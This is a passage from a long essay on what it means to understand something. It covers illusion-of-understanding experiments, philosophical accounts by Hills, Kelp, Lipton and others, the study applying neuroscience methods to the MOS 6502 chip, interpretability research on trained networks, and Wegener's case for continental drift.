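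Visible parts can also mislead people. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out much of how it works by following the chain from the pedals to the back wheel. She may then think she knows an explanation that she couldn't give with the bicycle out of sight. The illusion is strongest for devices with visible parts.

People may also misread the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not a lecture on radio waves. A participant who gives herself a 5 for locks may be thinking partly of how well she can use one. If so, her rating later drops partly because she realizes what the researchers meant, and her first answer was less foolish than it looks. The training on the scale should reduce this confusion but may not remove it.

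The experiments give good reason not to take people's word that they understand a mechanism, but they do not show that asking for an explanation measures understanding accurately. The second rating is still the participant's own opinion, and someone who has just struggled to write a paragraph may judge herself too harshly. The diagnostic question and Lawson's drawings are better in this respect because someone else can check the answers.

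### Explaining public policies

Policies are harder to explain than zips, and people often have strong opinions about them. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After each participant explained how two of the policies would work, the average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The drop was modest, and the participants had not claimed to understand much before it.

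The researchers also measured how extreme people's positions were, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (the strongest support or opposition). Among the 87 participants who stated their positions both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have moderated their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. To check for this, the researchers asked the other 111 participants for their positions only after explaining, and their average was 1.19.

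In a second experiment, the researchers analysed answers from 112 participants, of whom 47 explained how policies worked and 65 listed reasons for their own positions. Only those who explained the policies became more moderate. In a third experiment, participants could give a bonus of 20 cents to a group that campaigned on the policy. Among people with the strongest initial views, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had tried to explain how the policy worked.

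The effect on people's positions has not replicated well. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, and the third once, with 343, all in preregistered studies. Participants again reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become more moderate. The index of replications kept by FORRT, a research-training network, also lists a 2023 study in which Walker and colleagues found that people held more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy.

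The finding about understanding has therefore held up better than the finding about politics, which makes sense if people's positions rest partly on values. Someone who favours a flat tax because she thinks it fair for everyone to pay the same rate can keep that opinion after discovering that she cannot say how the tax would affect government revenue. The second experiment also shows that defending a position and explaining a mechanism are different tasks. As Fernbach and colleagues point out, people can draw their reasons from values, hearsay or general principles without knowing much about how the policy works.

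### Hills's abilities

Alison Hills argues that understanding why something is so consists of a set of abilities. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can infer the thing explained from the reason for it, and the reason from the thing explained. She can also make both inferences in similar cases. People can have these abilities to different degrees.

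A zip is a simple example. Its slider contains a Y-shaped channel. As the slider moves up, the arms of the Y bring the two rows of teeth together at an angle, so that the bump on each tooth enters a hollow in the tooth opposite. In the stem, the rows run parallel and the teeth can no longer slip out sideways. When the slider moves down, the wedge between the arms forces the teeth apart.

Someone who understands this can follow the description and explain it another way, perhaps with a drawing. If she learns that a slider has worn loose, she can work out that the teeth may pass through it without locking. If she sees a zip that keeps opening behind the slider, she can suggest that the slider is worn. She can also make a good guess about a resealable plastic bag whose slider presses a ridge into a groove.

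Rozenblit and Keil's procedure tests some of these abilities separately. The written explanation tests whether people can explain in their own words, and the diagnostic question tests whether they can draw conclusions. A participant could do badly at one and better at the other, which a single rating from 1 to 7 would not show.

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, objects to accounts that make understanding depend on abilities of this kind. He imagines a being that knows everything, including how all the facts support and explain one another, but cannot draw inferences and has never needed to. Kelp thinks this being understands everything, and concludes that understanding does not require the ability to infer.

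The example is too remote from human life to count for much against Hills. A person cannot store the answer to every question about zips, let alone about everything else, and has to work most answers out. For humans, drawing conclusions is a large part of understanding, even if a being with unlimited knowledge could understand without it.

Kelp's other example shows why abilities are not enough for understanding. A woman invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can extend the story, correct small mistakes in it and answer any question about it, but she understands no more about the evolution of elephants than she did before. Hills avoids this problem by requiring the right explanation. But an examiner who did not know the right explanation could easily mistake the woman for an expert.

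### Understanding without being able to explain

Peter Lipton argued that a person can understand something without having an explanation of it. In one of his cases, someone watches a working model of the planets. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every twenty-six months it drifts westwards for several weeks. The model shows that this happens when the Earth, on its faster inner track, catches up with Mars and passes it. Mars then appears to move backwards, as a slower car does against distant hills when you overtake it. The viewer may see why Mars reverses and still be unable to put it into words.

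She would probably pass most of Hills's tests. She could point to the place in the model where the reversal begins and predict that Jupiter will also seem to reverse when the Earth passes it. She fails only when asked to explain in her own words.

Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, replies that such a viewer does have an explanation, which she grasps without putting it into words. The explanation lies in how the backward motion depends on the two orbits, and she has grasped that dependence. On this view, Lipton has shown only that a person can understand something without being able to talk about it. This seems right about the planets, since it would be strange to say that she began to understand the motion of Mars only when she learned the vocabulary for describing it.

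But this reply would also have let many of Rozenblit and Keil's participants claim, after failing to explain a zip, that they grasped the explanation and merely lacked the words. The viewer's claim is believable because she can predict what Jupiter will do. A participant who says the same about bicycles and then draws a chain around both wheels has no such evidence. An unspoken explanation should therefore count only if the person can show it in some other way, such as by drawing, pointing, repairing or predicting.

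Another of Lipton's cases, which Kelp discusses at length, is harder to answer in this way, because the person can say everything she has grasped. In Galileo's thought experiment, a heavy body is tied to a light one and the two fall together. If heavier bodies fall faster, the light body should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy body alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy body, so it should also fall faster. It cannot do both, so how fast a body falls cannot depend on its weight, at least without air resistance.

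Lipton thinks that someone who follows this argument understands why weight makes no difference, although she has no explanation. She has ruled out the alternative but cannot say what makes bodies fall alike. Newton's physics explains why they do. Gravity pulls twice as hard on a body with twice the mass, but that body also needs twice the force to accelerate at the same rate, so the two effects cancel.

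Kareem Khalifa replied in 2013 that explanations set the ideal for understanding. He argued that Galileo's argument gives a person some understanding because it supplies part of what an explanation would give her, but that a good explanation would always give her more. Kelp answers with the case of a student who learns the correct explanation of falling from a teacher. She then hears Aristotle's view, that heavier bodies fall faster, and cannot tell which to accept. When she learns Galileo's argument, she can reject Aristotle's view. Her explanation hasn't changed, but she understands falling better, so Kelp concludes that an explanation alone cannot be the ideal.

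Khalifa anticipated part of this. He thinks someone who cannot rule out other explanations has only guessed the right one by luck, and so does not know it. Kelp replies that people can learn a correct explanation from a trustworthy source without considering any rivals, as the boy did with the faulty wiring.

Kelp's example of the student gives good reason to think that knowledge outside an explanation can improve understanding, but it is much less clear that such knowledge can replace an explanation. A person with only Galileo's argument knows that weight cannot affect how fast bodies fall, but she could not use the argument to work out what would happen if gravity pulled equally hard on all bodies. Someone with Newton's explanation could say that the heavier body would then fall more slowly. The first person understands something about falling, but rather little by the standard of a comprehensive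 explanation.

### How comprehensive an explanation must be

No explanation covers everything. Heck (2026) notes in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that completely understanding any event would require knowing every variable and condition in the system that produced it, which no human does. Keil (2003) observes that most scientists know quite deep causal patterns in a narrow area and rely on other people's expertise for the rest. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), he attributes much of the success of science to how well scientists learn to draw on that expertise.

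Relying on others causes trouble when a person mistakes their explanations for her own. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, warns that people may think they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust the source. The essay predicts that such illusions will grow as answers become easier to obtain. This prediction is plausible but still needs testing.

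Kelp proposes a standard that allows for incomplete explanations. Like Khalifa, he measures understanding against an ideal and thinks the context determines how much is enough. His ideal is to know everything about a thing and connect one's beliefs about it in the right way.

Suppose someone asks why only the right key opens the door. A householder might say that each lock fits one pattern of notches, and only the right key has it. This is true, and from it she can work out that a copy with the same notches will open the door too. But it does not explain how the notches affect whether the lock opens.

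A fuller explanation describes the parts. The key slides into a metal plug that can rotate inside a fixed housing. A row of narrow shafts runs from the housing down into the plug. Each shaft holds two pins, one on top of the other, and a spring that pushes them down. Without a key, the upper pins lie partly in the housing and partly in the plug, so the plug cannot turn. The right key lifts each pair until the break between its pins is level with the edge of the plug. No pin then crosses the edge, so the plug can turn and draw back the bolt. If a notch in the key is too deep, the upper pin still crosses the edge, and if it is too shallow, the lower pin does.

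Someone who grasps this can answer questions she has never heard. If a locksmith cut one of the lower pins in two, for example, that shaft would have two breaks instead of one, so a second key with a different notch would also open the door. From this she could work out how a caretaker's master key opens many doors whose own keys are all different.

She might still wrongly conclude that a burglar without the key would have to find the right combination by luck, because a lock with five pairs of pins, each requiring one of six heights, has 7,776 possible combinations. A still more detailed explanation would include the fact that no factory drills the shafts perfectly in line. As a result, one pin jams before the others when a burglar turns the plug gently. He can lift that pair until its break reaches the edge, and the plug then turns very slightly and stops the upper pin from falling back.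 Another pin jams, and he repeats the process. Since he can deal with the pairs one at a time, he has at most thirty heights to try.

An engineer could also describe the brass and the forces between its atoms. This would help explain why the pins do not break, but it would add almost nothing to the explanation of why the wrong key fails. Tiny drilling errors add nothing to that explanation either, but anyone who leaves them out will badly misjudge how secure the lock is. Whether more detail makes an explanation more comprehensive therefore depends on which questions the explanation is meant to answer. A detail belongs in it if leaving that detail out would make some of those answers wrong or impossible to give.

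An examiner has to settle the range of questions before testing an explanation. Otherwise the examiner could fail every locksmith by asking about atoms, or a householder could pass by answering only questions about which key to carry. If someone claims to understand how a lock works, a fair range would include what happens with a wrong key, a worn pin or a missing spring. If she also claims to know how secure the lock is, the range would have to include how a burglar might try to open it.

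## The microprocessor: what it is to grasp how parts form a whole

A door lock has so few parts that anyone who can describe them all will probably see how they work together. In a larger system, a person may know every part, and what happens when each one fails, and still not see how the parts produce what the system does. In 2017 two researchers deliberately created this situation with a computer chip.

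In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor, as if it were a brain. Many neuroscientists hope larger datasets will help them learn how brains process information, but nobody understands a brain well enough to check the conclusions. Engineers understand old microprocessors because they designed them, so Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the right answer. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether biologists could fix a radio with the methods they use on cells.

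### The chip and the three games

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran Atari's video game console. A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes, and used the photographs to work out how the 6502's 3,510 transistors connect. A transistor is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage at one determines whether current can flow between the other two.

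With this wiring diagram, a computer can simulate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor accurately enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording chose *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated them as three behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, because the simulation was much too slow to play. Each simulated second produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data. No neuroscientist has ever had such complete data about a brain, or been able to alter any part of one at will.

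### What the methods found

One way to study wiring is to sort components into types according to what they connect to. Jonas and Kording tried this on the part of the chip that contains three registers, small stores for the numbers the chip is working on. The groups made sense to anyone who already knew the chip. One contained transistors that hold a value between ticks of the chip's clock. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. Another controlled how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. The 6502 has only one physical type of transistor, but in a brain such groups might have been mistaken for different types of cell. Knowing that some of the transistors invert a signal also does not explain what the inversion is for.

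Jonas and Kording then lesioned the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay switched on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Of these lesions, 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Someone who reasoned as neuroscientists often do about brain damage might conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use.

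They also drew tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity changes with some feature of the world. Some neurons in the visual areas of the brain, for example, fire most for lines at a particular angle. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing, and plotted how often each transistor fired against the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors fired much more at certain brightnesses, some with a single peak. The paper shows five of these transistors, and none has anything directly to do with brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the curves reflect different stages of the game. If a game showed a dark screen while it was setting up, any transistor active during the set-up would appear to be tuned to dark pixels.

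They measured correlations in the firing of 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet large groups fired at the same moment far more often than independent transistors would. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. But the transistors produce similar statistics even though they interact in a very simple way, so we can learn little from the statistics about the underlying interactions.

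Measures of larger areas did slightly better. Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within regions of the chip, much as an electrode in a brain picks up many neurons at once, and found rhythms that differed between regions. These rhythms were side effects of the chip's work. They then used a method called Granger causality to test whether past activity in one region improved predictions of activity in another. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran *Pitfall*, they found no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although the chip's design shows that there is one.

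Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals are important, but someone who discovered them would still not know what the chip does between one clock tick and the next.

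### How an engineer sees the same chip

An engineer describes the chip as a hierarchy in which transistors form gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions. A gate is a small circuit that combines signals, with a high voltage standing for 1 and a low voltage for 0. In a NAND gate, two transistors sit one behind the other on a path from the output wire to ground. The output wire has a high voltage unless both transistors are on, which lets current drain away. The output is therefore 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate only if both are.

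An engineer can combine these gates into a one-bit adder, which adds two binary digits, A and B. The total can be 0, 1 or 2. Since 2 in binary is 10, the adder needs one output for the sum digit and another for the digit it carries to the next column.

| A | B | Carry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum digit is 1 when at least one input is 1 but not both. In a simple design, an OR gate tests whether at least one input is 1, a NAND gate tests whether the inputs are not both 1, and an AND gate combines the two results. The carry is the opposite of the NAND gate's output, so a single inverter produces it.

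To add longer numbers, engineers extend the adder to also take in the carry from the column to its right, then connect eight of these adders in a row. For example, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01 in binary. The right-hand column gives 0 and carries 1. The next column adds 1, 0 and the carried 1, which gives 0 and carries another 1. That carry becomes the 1 in the third column, so the result is 100, or 4.

Gates can also store numbers. If the output of a pair of inverters feeds back into its input, the pair holds a digit until another signal changes it, and eight such loops make a register. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. If the instruction is to add, these signals connect registers to the adder and store the result. The next instruction may send the result to memory. Running *Donkey Kong* takes a very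 long series of such steps.

An engineer who understands this can explain how a transistor might seem to belong to one game. Suppose that in the adder's NAND gate, the transistor that responds to B is stuck on. The gate now gives 0 whenever A is 1, even when B is 0. The adder still gets 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 1 right, but for 1 + 0 it gives a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which makes 2. A game that didn't add 1 + 0 while starting up would still draw its first picture, but a game that did might fail. Nearly every program would soon need to add 1 + 0, but many transistors serve operations that programs use less often.

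A neuroscientist with only the lesion results could say what each of 3,510 changes would do to three games. She could not say what two lesions together would do, or what any lesion would do to *Asteroids*, a game Jonas and Kording did not test. If a critic suggested that the transistor she linked to *Donkey Kong* merely helps to add, she would have no reply. The engineer can answer the critic and work out the new cases because she sees how the transistor contributes to the gate, the gate to the adder, and the adder to the game.

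### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist, set out three levels at which a person can understand a system that processes information. Jonas and Kording credit the scheme to him and Tomaso Poggio. At the level of the task, the person knows what problem the system solves. At the level of the procedure, she knows how the system represents the problem and what steps it takes. At the level of the hardware, she knows which physical parts carry out these steps. For the row of adders, the task is to add two numbers, the procedure is to write them in binary and carry from column to column, and the hardware is transistors.

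Knowing a system at one level is not enough to work out the others. A child who adds on paper follows nearly the same procedure as the chip, but with very different hardware. A child who starts at 5 and counts up three more does the same task by a different procedure.

Jonas and Kording's methods revealed plenty about the hardware but not the procedure. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly concludes that a complete wiring diagram shows which parts can influence one another, but not what the system computes. Marr had compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying a bird's flight through its feathers, and Pocket's *how brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* connects his remark with the chip study.

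Knowing the wiring is still valuable. Jonas and Kording point out that they could not have simulated the chip without it, and that better theories would have helped, because researchers who knew that the chip had adders could have searched for them. A person who suspects that a circuit adds in binary can search the wiring for columns that pass a carry to their neighbours. She can use the wiring to test that idea, but she has to get the idea from somewhere else.

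### Three accounts of systematic grasp

Philosophers disagree about what the engineer has that the neuroscientist with the lesion results lacks. Linda Zagzebski describes understanding as seeing how parts relate to other parts, and perhaps also to the whole. Someone who has memorized the wiring diagram knows every connection between the parts, but she cannot say what any of them contributes to the game, so she has at most half of what Zagzebski describes.

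Zagzebski also ties understanding to the ability to give reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some people can tell the sex of a day-old chick without being able to say how, and it seems natural to call this knowledge. It would be much stranger to say that someone understands the American Civil War if they cannot describe how its elements depend on one another. By this standard, a technician who could repair the 6502 by feel but could not explain the repair would not understand the chip. That seems too strict if, like the viewer of Lipton's model planets, she could predict something new, such as the effect of a fault she had never seen.

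Kvanvig puts coherence at the centre of his account of understanding. He credited the reader of the Comanche history with understanding because she saw how the facts fitted together. The engineer's beliefs are coherent in the same way, because what she believes about gates explains what she believes about adders. The lesion results are mostly unconnected, but an ingenious neuroscientist could fit them into a theory. She might suppose that the *Donkey Kong* transistors form a scattered *Donkey Kong* centre, that the tuned transistors send it information about the screen, and that the rhythms synchronise the two. This theory is coherent and fits several of the findings, but Kvanvig would still deny that she understands the chip, because he requires her central beliefs to be true and these are false. His account gives the right answer here only because it requires truth, since the neuroscientist's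 beliefs are coherent too.

Externalists such as Grimm, Greco and Finnur Dellsén hold that a person grasps dependence in the world itself. On their view, the *Donkey Kong* theorist fails because nothing in the chip depends on anything else in the way she imagines. Grimm compares what a person grasps to a map on which arrows run from each thing to whatever depends on it. The person must be able to imagine changing one item and follow the arrows to the consequences, as the engineer did with the stuck transistor.

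The chip study also causes some trouble for this view, because the lesion results are truths about dependence. Whether *Donkey Kong* starts depends on well over 1,500 individual transistors. If grasping dependence were enough for understanding, anyone who memorized the results would understand the chip rather well. Defenders of the view can reply that the results link each transistor directly to a game, with no steps in between, so this person can look up each consequence but can't work out one from another. This reply seems right, but it means that understanding requires grasping dependence in an organized form, with gates, adders and registers between the transistors and the game. The dependence view then needs something like Zagzebski's relation of parts to the whole.

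Someone with a copy of the simulation could also find out what any change would do by making the change and running the program. Her answers would all be correct, even if she had never heard of an adder. To grasp the dependence herself, she would have to reach at least some of the answers without the program.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which draws on the chip study, proposes a more practical test. A description of a circuit is good enough if it lets a person predict the smallest changes that would make the circuit do something else of the person's choosing. For example, an engineer could make the row of adders subtract by flipping every binary digit of the number to be subtracted and feeding a 1 into the right-hand column as a carry. With four digits, 3 − 1 becomes 0011 + 1110 + 1, which gives 0010, or 2, once she ignores the final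 carry. The lesion results would not lead anyone to this change, because they record only which games failed. An examiner can also apply the test without first deciding which philosopher is right.

### Objections to the study

Many critics of the study doubt that a chip is a good stand-in for a brain. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that the two are "not really comparable". He said that one group's failure with a chip does not show that a whole field, which has spent decades developing its own tools and theories, will fail with the brain. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist quoted in Anixneuseis' *Through a glass, darkly*, objects that the 6502 is about as unlike a brain as a processor could be, because it does one thing after another while a brain does many things at once.

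Jonas and Kording accept that the brain evolved while a small team of engineers designed the chip, and that readers should be cautious about generalizing from one to the other. But they think most of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It is also much smaller, it does not behave randomly, and researchers can do any experiment on it.

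This is a good reply to the objection that brains are more complicated, but a weaker one if the chip's design made it unsuitable for these methods. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a blog post by a neuroscientist, argues that it did. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that a game designer can ignore transistors and a chip designer can ignore games. We therefore have little reason to expect one transistor's activity to correspond to anything in *Donkey Kong*. Brains have no such separation. Learning can change an animal's behaviour only by gradually changing how its neurons connect and fire, and individual neurons may come to track things that matter to the animal. Neuroscientists have found cells that respond selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and have erased specific memories in animals. The post's author thinks training shapes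 neural networks in a similar way, so the same methods should work better on them than on a microprocessor.

The argument is plausible, and it weakens any direct inference from the chip to the brain or to a trained model. But it does not make a tuning curve sufficient evidence on its own. Some of the chip's transistors also had impressive tuning curves that meant nothing, and a researcher who did not already know the chip could not have told this from the curves. The author also claims less than the title might suggest, namely that neuroscientists can find activity that follows events in the world, and can sometimes change behaviour by altering it, but cannot explain step by step how a brain or a language model produces a given result.

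There may also be no account like the engineer's for the brain. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether a hierarchy can summarize it. If no hierarchy can, a person who cannot give a neat account, like one of gates and adders, may not have missed anything. She would still need to see how the parts depend on one another, but those dependencies may not form tidy layers.

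Other objections concern the experiments, and Jonas and Kording raise several of these themselves. A game uses many parts of the chip at once, so the lesions could not isolate any single operation. The chip's failures would have been much easier to interpret if it had just repeated one sum. The recordings also covered only the start of each game.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticize lesioning one part at a time. They used a process modelled on evolution to produce a very small neural network that plays *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. When they silenced its neurons one by one, losing neuron 0 hardly seemed to matter. But when they cut single connections, cutting the one from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage, even though silencing the whole neuron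 had also removed that connection.

One possible explanation is that a malfunctioning part can do more damage than a missing one. That would also matter for the chip study, since Jonas and Kording jammed transistors in the on position rather than removing them.

Fakhar and Hilgetag then lesioned many combinations of parts and measured how much the score changed, on average, when they added a given part to the damage. This average is called the Shapley value, after a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Testing every combination takes too long for all but the smallest systems, so they sampled 1,000 orderings of the parts. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. Their method would probably rank the 6502's transistors more fairly, but a ranking would not explain how the chip adds. Even for their own network, they had to examine how the neurons worked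 before they could trace the most important contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

The objections mostly don't apply to Jonas and Kording's wider proposal that scientists should test their methods on systems they already understand. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends the same practice for research on tinnitus and notes that AI researchers already test new methods on artificial data with known properties.

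### Coordinated methods for trained models

Researchers who try to explain AI systems can also end up with a collection of separate results. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe most research on explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many methods and match each one to a particular user and question. One such method, LIME, builds a simple surrogate model to show which features of an input counted most towards one classification. Another kind can identify what a rejected loan applicant would have had to change to get the loan. Kästner and Crook consider these methods useful, but they think no number of such answers will show how a model works as a whole.

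They illustrate this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlighted the label would show where the mistake came from, but not why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. Researchers who studied the model's internals found components that responded both to pictures of things and to written words. This finding let them explain the mistake and predict others like it.

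Kästner and Crook recommend that researchers study a complex trained model as biologists study an organism. Biologists divide what the organism does into smaller functions, look for the part that performs each one, interfere with that part, and try to work out how the parts function together. Each result helps them choose the next experiment. Jonas and Kording, by contrast, mostly applied their methods separately, to see what each would produce.

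The main example is Chris Olah and colleagues' study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, and sorted the neurons into families. Some seemed to detect curves. The researchers followed the connections back towards the input and found that simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and slight curves, which combine into detectors for full curves.

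At this point the claim that these neurons detected curves had no better support than the claim that some transistors seemed tuned to a certain brightness. Olah and colleagues therefore tested a rival explanation, that the neurons responded only to certain curved objects. They showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons still responded. One of the researchers then used their explanation to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved very much like the original. The circuit involves more than 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

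Kästner and Crook reply to several objections. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but they expect many of the same patterns to recur within such a model, so researchers need not examine each parameter. If some functions are spread over many neurons, researchers will have to look for units other than neurons. The work is slow and expensive, but findings about one model may carry over to others. They concede that it will never let researchers predict precisely everything a model will do once people use it.

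Another objection is that biologists, after all their efforts, still do not understand the brain. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers know all of a trained model's weights, can perform any experiment on it, and can design future models to be easier to study. The chip study shows that the first two advantages are not enough, because Jonas and Kording had both with the 6502. Any reason for optimism lies mainly in how researchers combine their experiments, and the curve circuit is good evidence that this can work.

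This is still only one circuit in the early layers of one network, InceptionV1. Kästner and Crook want explanations that capture a model's entire functional structure. Researchers have since come close to this for a tiny network that does modular addition, but nobody has done it for InceptionV1. No one can be sure in advance that a large network will divide into parts as conveniently as the 6502 does. Kästner and Crook regard how well a network divides as a matter of degree, which researchers can settle only by trying to take particular networks apart.

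## Continental drift: whether understanding requires a defence against critics

An engineer who understands an old microprocessor can answer almost any objection to her account of it because she can ask the people who designed the chip, but scientists who explain something new have nobody to ask. Early in the twentieth century, Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. His explanation was broad, well connected and largely right, but he could not answer the strongest objection to it. If understanding requires a defence against critics, Wegener may not have understood continental drift.

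### The case for drift

Wegener presented the idea to a meeting of geologists in January 1912. According to the Geological Society's *100 years of mobilism*, he told them that a supercontinent, Pangaea, had broken up and that today's oceans had opened between the pieces. Others had already noticed that the coasts of Africa and South America have similar outlines. The US Geological Survey credits Wegener with looking for many further lines of evidence, which he set out in a book in 1915.

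Some of this evidence came from fossils. *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that lived in shallow water about 280 million years ago, left remains only in southern Africa and the part of South America that would have been next to it. It could hardly have swum across an ocean. The rocks also match, since a belt of folded mountains reaches the sea near the Cape of Good Hope and a similar belt begins across the Atlantic, south of Buenos Aires. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper. The edges of two pieces might fit by chance, but the lines of print are unlikely to match as well unless the pieces were once joined.

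Traces of ancient ice were perhaps Wegener's best evidence. About 300 million years ago, glaciers scratched the bedrock and dropped boulders in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If the continents had been where they are now, ice sheets would have covered parts of the tropics while the plants that became coal grew in warm swamps in Europe and North America. Placing the southern continents together around the South Pole joins the traces into a single ice cap, with the coal swamps near the equator.

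Wegener's pieces of evidence constrain one another. He could not slide Africa along the map to improve the fit of the coasts without moving the fossils, the mountains and the ice. He therefore had a systematic grasp of at least part of his subject, and he could say what geologists should find in new places.

Wegener could also answer the defenders of rival theories. Many geologists believed that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, and that its surface wrinkled into mountains like the skin of a drying apple. In the third edition of his book, Wegener (1922) argued that cooling could not account for all the compression in the Alps, and that shrinkage around a whole circle of the globe would not be concentrated at one point. Other geologists explained the fossils by supposing that land bridges had once crossed the oceans and then sunk. But continents are made of lighter rock that floats on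 denser rock, so a bridge of the same light rock should not sink.

Ocean Science History's *The Origin of Oceans* (2016) describes a further difficulty with land bridges, whose rise and fall should have left a record of the sea advancing over the continents. The rocks contain no such record. It was also unclear where enough water would have come from to fill the new basins if large pieces of continent had sunk. Drift avoids both problems because the total areas of land and sea stay the same as the continents move.

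### What Wegener could not answer

To explain how continents could move, Wegener suggested two forces: the tidal pull of the Moon and Sun, and the slight push towards the equator that the Earth's rotation gives a floating continent. In *The Earth* (1924), the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that both were far too weak. He estimated that a tidal force strong enough to move continents would have stopped the Earth's rotation within a year.

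Wegener defended continental drift by arguing that rock might yield to a weak force over a very long time, just as sealing wax shatters under a hammer but slowly sags under its own weight. Jeffreys answered that a weak force will not deform a material strong enough to resist it, however long the force lasts. The Earth's rock seemed strong enough, since mountains do not sag flat.

Other critics noticed a tension within the theory. Wegener thought that South America had pushed westwards through the floor of the Pacific, and that the floor's resistance had crumpled the continent's front edge into the Andes. The critics objected that a floor weak enough to let a continent through should have been too weak to crumple it. This objection was more damaging than a missing detail because it concerned how two parts of his explanation fitted together.

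Wegener also badly misjudged the speed of drift. In the 1929 edition of his book, the last, he put Greenland's westward motion at about 36 metres a year. The modern value for its separation from Europe is about two centimetres a year, so his figure was well over a thousand times too high. It came from two measurements of longitude in western Greenland, made in 1922 and 1927 with the help of radio time signals. Observers found longitude by comparing local time with the time at a known place, and the two results differed by about nine-tenths of a second. At that latitude this amounts to roughly 180 metres, or 36 metres a year, but an error of a second was quite possible. Wegener also trusted the result because it fitted his mistaken belief that Greenland had parted from Europe only 50,000 to 100,000 years earlier, which would have required about that speed.

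Wegener conceded in 1929 that no Newton had yet appeared to explain the force behind continental drift. This is a fair defence of the claim that the continents moved, because people can have excellent evidence that something moves without knowing what moves it. Kepler, for example, described the orbits of the planets correctly long before Newton explained them. But the concession doesn't defend any account of how the continents moved, and by this time Wegener did not really have one.

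Wegener took criticism seriously. In the preface to the fourth edition of *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, he wrote that he had revised the book so thoroughly that it had almost changed its character. *Geological Tests of the Hypothesis of Continental Drift* contrasts Wegener, who published a supposition and then altered it many times, with Darwin, who gathered arguments for about twenty years before his idea matured.

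### What later geologists could answer

In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a different source of motion. Radioactive elements heat the Earth's interior, and he suggested that this heat keeps the solid rock below the crust slowly circulating. In his account, hot rock rises beneath a continent, spreads sideways and pulls the continent apart. The pieces travel on the moving rock until it cools and sinks again.

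A defender of drift could now reply to Jeffreys that the continents do not have to force their way through anything, because the rock beneath carries them. She could also name a source of energy far greater than the tides. But if Jeffreys asked how she knew that the convection currents existed, she could say little. Holmes himself regarded the idea as speculative until independent evidence supported it. Wegener mentioned convection in 1929 and died in Greenland the following year.

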